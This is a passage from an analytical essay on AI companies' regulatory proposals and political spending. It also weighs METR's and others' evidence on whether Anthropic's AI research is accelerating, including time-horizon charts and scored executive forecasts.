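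OpenAI was more precise about preemption in June, when it published a framework for federal legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified preemption "far more fully" than the thresholds, the measurements or the institutions that would assess the models. Everything else depended on those parts, but OpenAI mostly left them to policymakers. If Congress had enacted only the detailed parts, OpenAI would have gained relief from state laws and taken on few new duties.

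Hassabis's proposed standards body could be stronger if it closely followed its model, FINRA. FINRA can fine or expel American stockbrokers, but only because federal law makes them join and puts FINRA under a government regulator. Without such a law, an AI body would depend on companies choosing to obey, and Meta could stay out. Member companies would also pay for the body and probably help to write its rules, which would favour large developers over small ones. Common Dreams considers Amodei's plan more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

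Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to common standards on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press reported that the signatories promised to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed it but argued that a single company breaking its promise could endanger the public. The companies led by Zuckerberg and Huang, who oppose much of what Amodei wants, also signed, so we can infer almost nothing about a company's beliefs from its signature.

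### Political spending

Brockman has funded a different message from the one he signed in November. In 2025, he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules and for a single national framework. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz is its other main backer. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The Brockmans gave as individuals, before OpenAI's November proposal. If he has since changed his mind, he could easily show it by publicly breaking with the group.

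Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want safeguards on AI. Meta prefers to run its own groups and planned to spend $65 million on state elections, The New York Times reported that month. These early sums give opponents of regulation far more money than its supporters.

Anthropic's gift is large by the standards of AI safety campaigns but small for the company, which took in $20 million about every two and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Not all of its lobbying concerns safety, and in California it spent at least $90,000 in a year lobbying for policies that favour data centres.

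This spending is evidence that salesmanship isn't Anthropic's main motive, because a company that only wanted attention would gain nothing from electing people who might regulate it. Belief and rivalry explain the spending about equally well.

### Who would bear the burden

The table estimates how each measure would affect its sponsor compared with other frontier developers.

| Measure | Main sponsor among the companies | Burden on the sponsor compared with rivals |
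|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties under the EU AI Act | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Lower for all developers, higher for their customers |
| SB 1047 | Musk, with faint support from Anthropic | Similar, but heavier for Meta's open models |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Slightly less |
| Preemption without strong federal rules | OpenAI in 2025 | Lower for all large developers |
| White House accord | All six companies | Negligible for all |
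| Anthropic's October draft | Anthropic | Similar duties, but Anthropic gains most from the limits on government |
| Risk assessments, tests and evaluators | Anthropic | Less, because it already does much of this |
| 60 to 90 days' wait | Anthropic | Equal or more, if its AI speeds up its research most |
| Capability thresholds | Anthropic and OpenAI | More for whichever company is ahead |
| Stricter state laws and full liability | Anthropic | Similar, and higher for companies with many customers |
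| Chip controls | Anthropic | Much less, since Nvidia and Chinese developers pay |
| Standards body | Google DeepMind | Similar for large developers, more for small ones |

The rivalry view explains the chip controls well and the rules on testing fairly well. It does not explain why Amodei would volunteer for a waiting period that might hurt Anthropic more than Meta, or for thresholds that the leading company reaches first. Nor does it explain the October draft, because a law that almost never stops a model would hardly slow a company's rivals. The draft looks more like a company's attempt to protect itself from the government.

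Amodei's most demanding proposals have so far appeared only in an essay. The new Congress meets in January, and Anthropic still has to give it a revised bill. If the text its lobbyists give lawmakers includes the waiting period and the power to stop training, that will be good evidence that Amodei means what he wrote. If it includes neither, Sacks will have been right that Anthropic asks for one thing in public and another in private.

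## Whether AI is advancing as fast as they say

If people with no stake in the business measure AI progress and find the pace that Amodei describes, his description can be explained without a hidden motive. That finding would not prove why he spoke, since true claims can also be used to sell a product, but a large exaggeration would need explaining. His easiest claim to check is from September, when he said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI.

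### Five statements about one company

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its Risk Report | How much AI speeds up its research | Significantly, but by less than two times |
| 12 September | Amodei | The pace of AI progress since about the summer | "Drastically faster" |
| 17 September | Anthropic | The share of its AI research that Claude "leads" | 26 per cent in August, under 1 per cent in February |
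| 22 September | Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | How much AI speeds up its research | At least 1.5 times, with no sustained doubling |
| 5 November | METR | How fast Anthropic's models are improving | About twice the earlier rate, perhaps 1.3 or 3 times |

A system card is the technical document that a company publishes with a new model. The estimate of 1.5 times comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

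The results differ less than they seem to. When Claude "leads" a piece of research, it does the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work qualified. If Claude did the 26 per cent of research it leads instantly, and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, the research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. A rise in Claude's share from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is therefore compatible with a fairly modest speed-up, though this calculation leaves out the help AI gives with work that people still lead.

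METR measured the change in pace from all causes, while the system card covered only the part due to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, short of a doubling.

Amodei was right about the direction and probably about the main cause, but "drastic" was a stronger word than his company's published figures supported at the time. At 1.5 times the old rate, a company makes nine months' progress in six, which is a lot but perhaps not drastic. METR also dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, well before the summer, and thinks other causes played a large part at first.

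Anthropic had been more alarmed in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the unpublished version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the speed-up just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In the public version, it wrote only "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic did publicly admit it was less confident than before, because models scored so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer registered improvement.

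A company that wanted to frighten or excite people would have published the higher figure. But Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a lower one, since its safety policy has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

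### How METR reached its estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

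Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. They found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When they included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The lower figure matters because Amodei wants a law for the whole industry, and the evidence of a doubling concerns only his company.

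METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It saw no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about this several times as it learned more.

A steeper trend is also hard to distinguish from a single leap. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 153 on Anthropic's index and Mythos Preview, from April, at about 161. At the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, two months should have added 2.6 points, but the gain was about 8, or 5.4 more than expected. A year that contained this leap but was otherwise normal would show 1.35 times the usual progress. Anthropic's estimates also depended on where the new trend began. Growth rose by a factor of 1.86 if it began with Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6,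 one model later.

LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph and argues in *Shortform* (2026) that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. That would still be a considerable acceleration, but less than a doubling.

thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could see a leap at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the Haiku 5.5 system card, was 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that nobody outside can test.

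Readers cannot check most of the rest either. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second could reflect concern about safety or about competition from Google.

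The public therefore has to trust METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also needs the companies' permission to do this kind of work, which gives it some reason not to annoy them. But its record is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Team members also disagreed among themselves, and METR attributes the estimate of a doubling only to most of the staff on the project.

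METR lists reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently.

### Why employees give much higher figures

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

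METR has particular reason to distrust such estimates. In a trial it ran from February to June 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. Sceptics still cite this slowdown, but it reflects tools from early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second attempt, with newer tools. So many programmers refused to work without AI that the sample was no longer representative, and the new data probably understate the benefit.

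Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, research as a whole would speed up by less, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes about 54 hours (50 + 4.2), which is 1.85 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace.

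METR's Thomas Kwa thinks AI could plausibly have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. If the half of their work that isn't coding were a strict bottleneck, they could have used at most twice as much code. So either the extra code lets them work differently, for example by running many more experiments, or much of it isn't very useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also says AI is very unlikely to be as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

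### Why the best-known chart has stopped working

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model many tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to hours. The model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to it to find the length at which the rate crosses 50 per cent.

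| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months. This is strong evidence of rapid progress, but the chart got steeper in 2024, so these data can't confirm that progress sped up again in 2026.

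METR considers any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable, because its test set has too few tasks that long. If a model passes five of ten very long tasks, its true success rate could be between about 19 and 81 per cent, so its horizon could be far longer or shorter than estimated. The range was already wide for Opus 4.5, extending beyond 20 hours when METR's first estimate was 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

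The same article shows that a model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.5 succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 27 minutes, about a tenth of its horizon at 50 per cent. A business that needs dependable work would care more about the 80 per cent horizon.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, guessed that progress would slow down in 2026 and 2027 and expected the 2026 data to show whether the trend could last. But most newer models are now beyond the scale of the time-horizon chart, so it can't settle the question. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still getting better at work relevant to AI research and were also getting harder to measure.

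### Forecasts that have come due

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "materially change the output of companies" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025: AI agents will be "far from reliable" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |
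| Amodei, March 2025: "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, October 2025: "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's own measurements |

Amodei made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations and added that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. In October 2025 he claimed that the 90 per cent had come true inside Anthropic. But the company's figure for May 2026 was over 80 per cent of merged code, which suggests the share was still below 90. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited that figure. At Google, AI generated about half of new code in 2026. So Amodei missed his deadline by at least eight months at the company he runs, and by longer elsewhere, although the rise was still remarkable.

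Musk's forecast failed on any reasonable test. At the end of 2025, the best model failed half of METR's tasks that take a skilled person about five hours. The 27-minute figure for reliable work supports Marcus's forecast for that year over Altman's. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, is better known for writing in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He set no deadline, so nobody can score that claim properly, but progress since then counts against it.

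OpenAI itself judged whether it had met Altman's target of building a research intern, which he had said it might miss entirely. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours, which is roughly what one would expect of an intern.

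Another forecast, from Anthropic, is almost due. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. McCandlish wrote in November that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Barring a sudden change, Anthropic's forecast will also be too early.

All three of the executives' missed forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Honest forecasters should sometimes predict too little progress, so this pattern fits salesmanship or motivated belief better than plain belief. But three forecasts are a small sample, and in August 2026 Anthropic published a figure for its own speed-up that METR considered too low.

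### People who do not sell models

Forecasters outside the companies have often underestimated how fast AI would advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on other questions) when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

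The institute's newer panel expects AGI much later than the companies do. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert forecast AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. But the institute thinks recent test results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

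The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, expects much faster change. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, imagined AI taking over AI research during 2027. Later that year Kokotajlo moved his own central estimate back to around 2030, but thezvi judges that METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. More than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper on the pace of AI in September 2026. Some of its tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026).

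Bengio had been describing rapid progress before the companies' campaign. In 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained why an international report on AI safety needed an update within its first year. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to 25 per cent that year, largely without bigger training runs. The paper also warned that developers sometimes tune models to do better on tests in ways that do not carry over to real work. None of the three sells a frontier model, though anyone who has forecast danger for years has a reputational interest in being proved right.

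### The case for a slower pace

The technologist Ramez Naam most directly disputes the fast forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so their results miss many of the complications of ordinary work. Naam therefore looks at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that it completes far shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. From June to October, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted.

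This contradicts METR less than it appears to. METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks and was unsure how far the acceleration extends to vaguer ones. Naam's data also come from different companies, because Anthropic has published too little for the same analysis. An AI company could be improving its models twice as fast on clear tasks while they remain poor at vaguely defined work. That would still be enough reason to worry about hacking, where the target is clear and attackers can easily tell whether they have succeeded, but it would be much weaker evidence that AI will run a research laboratory by itself next year.

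Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow economic change depends on how quickly people adopt AI, so it would hold even if METR's estimate were exactly right.

Combined revenue, which might seem a better guide to real usefulness than test scores, can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, without Google, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026, but he notes that the acceleration partly reflects Anthropic's rising share. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, and another starts with 10 and multiplies it by ten, their total grows 3.7 times in the first year and 4.9 times in the second. Anthropic's growth of 47 per cent in the third quarter is equivalent to about 4.7 times a year,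 well below its earlier pace.

### How fast, and what that says about motive

The evidence suggests that AI is improving quickly on clear, checkable tasks and that Anthropic's progress on them has probably accelerated to between 1.3 and 3 times its earlier pace. AI itself is likely the main reason for the acceleration. The evidence for a similar acceleration across the industry is weaker, and nobody has shown that AI will take over AI research in 2027. Executives expected AI to change ordinary work sooner than it has, and many independent forecasters underestimated how well it would do in tests.

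This supports Amodei's explanation of why he changed his message in 2026. METR's staff had no shares to sell, and the evidence inside Anthropic surprised them too. Someone who saw that evidence earlier could reasonably have concluded that the situation had changed, so the timing of his first essay can be explained without the share sale. The sale may still have influenced the timing, because news that a company's models are improving twice as fast is also good news for its investors.

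METR's figures count most against the idea that the warnings disguise disappointing models, since METR saw the unreleased models and found that they were improving faster than the public ones. The figures are little help in judging whether he also wanted to hold back rivals or sell shares.
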